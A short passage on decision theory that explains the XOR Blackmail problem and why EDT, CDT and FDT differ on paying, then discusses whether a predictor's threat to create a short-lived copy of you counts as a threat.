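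Some demands for money are neither threats nor offers. In a problem Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR Blackmail, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to you only if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and you will send her $1,000, or there are termites and you won't. EDT recommends paying, because you would then learn that your house is fine. But the predictor hasn't offered to do anything about the termites, and paying doesn't remove them. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the money.

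Whether the later-copy threat is a threat also depends on what you value. If you would be glad to have another copy, even for an hour, then the predictor is promising you a reward for refusing.

The predictor's intentions don't directly affect the copy. A copy made for extortion has the same hour of life and loses the same future as one made for an experiment. But its hour may be worse, because it remembers the demand and may realize that the predictor made it only to punish you for refusing.
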